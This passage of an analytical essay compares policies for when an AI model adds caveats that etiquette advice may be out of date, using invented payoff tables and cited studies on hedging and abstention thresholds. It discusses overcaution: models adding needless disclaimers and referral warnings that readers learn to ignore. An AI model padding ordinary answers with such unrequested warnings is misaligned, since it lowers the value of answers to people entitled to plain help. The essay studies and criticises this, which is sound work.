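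In another example, a user asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant confidently named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason, while GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's with the Los Angeles Dodgers. OpenAI calls the older model's answer staler. A caveat would have improved that answer slightly, but the newer model fixed the problem by using web results better. Searching helps less with questions about manners, because it often finds no evidence as definite as a signed contract.

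A model can give fewer caveats without the remaining ones getting worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, includes results on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. Compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, the new model scored 4.0 points higher on hedging when no further information could remove the uncertainty. But it scored 5.5 points lower on accuracy when the local health system might matter and the conversation didn't make this obvious. Questions about office manners have the same difficulty, because users rarely describe their office. The results are only modest evidence that a developer can cut needless caveats and keep the useful ones, because the test covers health advice and the overall score fell by 1.3 points.

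### Four policies

A developer could have a model never add temporal caveats, always add them, add them only above a threshold, or search the web before answering. The table compares these policies in the same invented units, with advice without a caveat set at zero. For always adding a caveat, q is 0.05 and d is 0.02, on the assumption that readers have grown used to the disclaimers. For searching first, the assumptions are that waiting subtracts 0.5, and that the search corrects outdated advice 20 percent of the time and replaces good advice with bad 10 percent of the time.

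| Policy | Thank-you note | AI-written message |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Always | −0.62 | −0.16 |
| Only if p is above 21 percent | 0 | +1.65 |
| Search first | −1.15 | +0.75 |

**Never adding a caveat** is right for the thank-you note. For the AI-written message, it gives the reader false confidence and omits a caveat worth 1.65. It also makes reliable and doubtful advice look the same.

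**Always adding a caveat** doesn't help with the thank-you note, and by the time the AI-written message comes up, the reader has stopped noticing the caveat. On both questions, this policy does worse than giving no caveat. Its one advantage is that the model doesn't have to judge which customs change. Models come close to this policy on mental health. Flathers and colleagues found that they recommended a professional in 95 percent of replies to patients and caregivers, but in 66 percent when the same cases came from clinicians, so models can adjust a warning to the reader. They could do the same for manners, for example by leaving out advice to check the staff handbook when the user is the manager who wrote it.

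The threshold policy gets both examples right, but only because the calculation gives a good estimate of p. If the model estimated p at 25 percent for the thank-you note, it would add a harmful caveat, and if it estimated p at 15 percent for the AI-written message, it would leave out a useful one. The policy would also have missed the sudden end of handshakes in 2020.

A developer can at least make the threshold explicit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering with confidence x is x − (1 − x) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when x is above t. A developer can apply the same rule to caveats. If the threshold for p is 21 percent, the model adds a caveat whenever it is less than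 79 percent confident that its advice is current.

Models may not follow such an instruction reliably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests openly available models at several stated thresholds and distinguishes saying "I don't know" from following the threshold. It also corrects the 2025 proposal, which lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 percent when the formula gives 3. Researchers disagree about whether training can solve the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that one model could be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to train such a model, but cites an argument that no single model has the capacity to suit every level of risk.

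Developers also can't just use the hedges that models add on their own. Sadi and colleagues found that hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged answers 40 percent. Hedging scored 0.56 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Anthropic has moved toward having Claude search first. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, quotes an April instruction that Claude should use a tool to find missing information before asking the person to look it up. A search can find sudden changes that the threshold policy would miss. Frequent searching also doesn't become less useful over time, because its benefit doesn't depend on the reader's attention.

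But searching for advice on thank-you notes makes the user wait for an answer the model already had, and may replace it with a worse one. For the AI-written message, a search can't show what is normal in the user's office, which is why the table lists a 20 percent chance that searching corrects outdated advice. Searching would beat the caveat if that chance were above 30 percent, which is plausible for an assistant that can read the employer's current AI policy.

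A developer can combine the two better policies by having the model answer the thank-you question directly and search only when p is above the threshold. If the search settles the matter, the model gives the answer with its source and date. If it doesn't, as will often happen with the AI-written message, the model recommends what to do and suggests asking the colleague. This combination still depends on estimating p, so it would improve most if developers kept a short, dated list of customs they know are changing.
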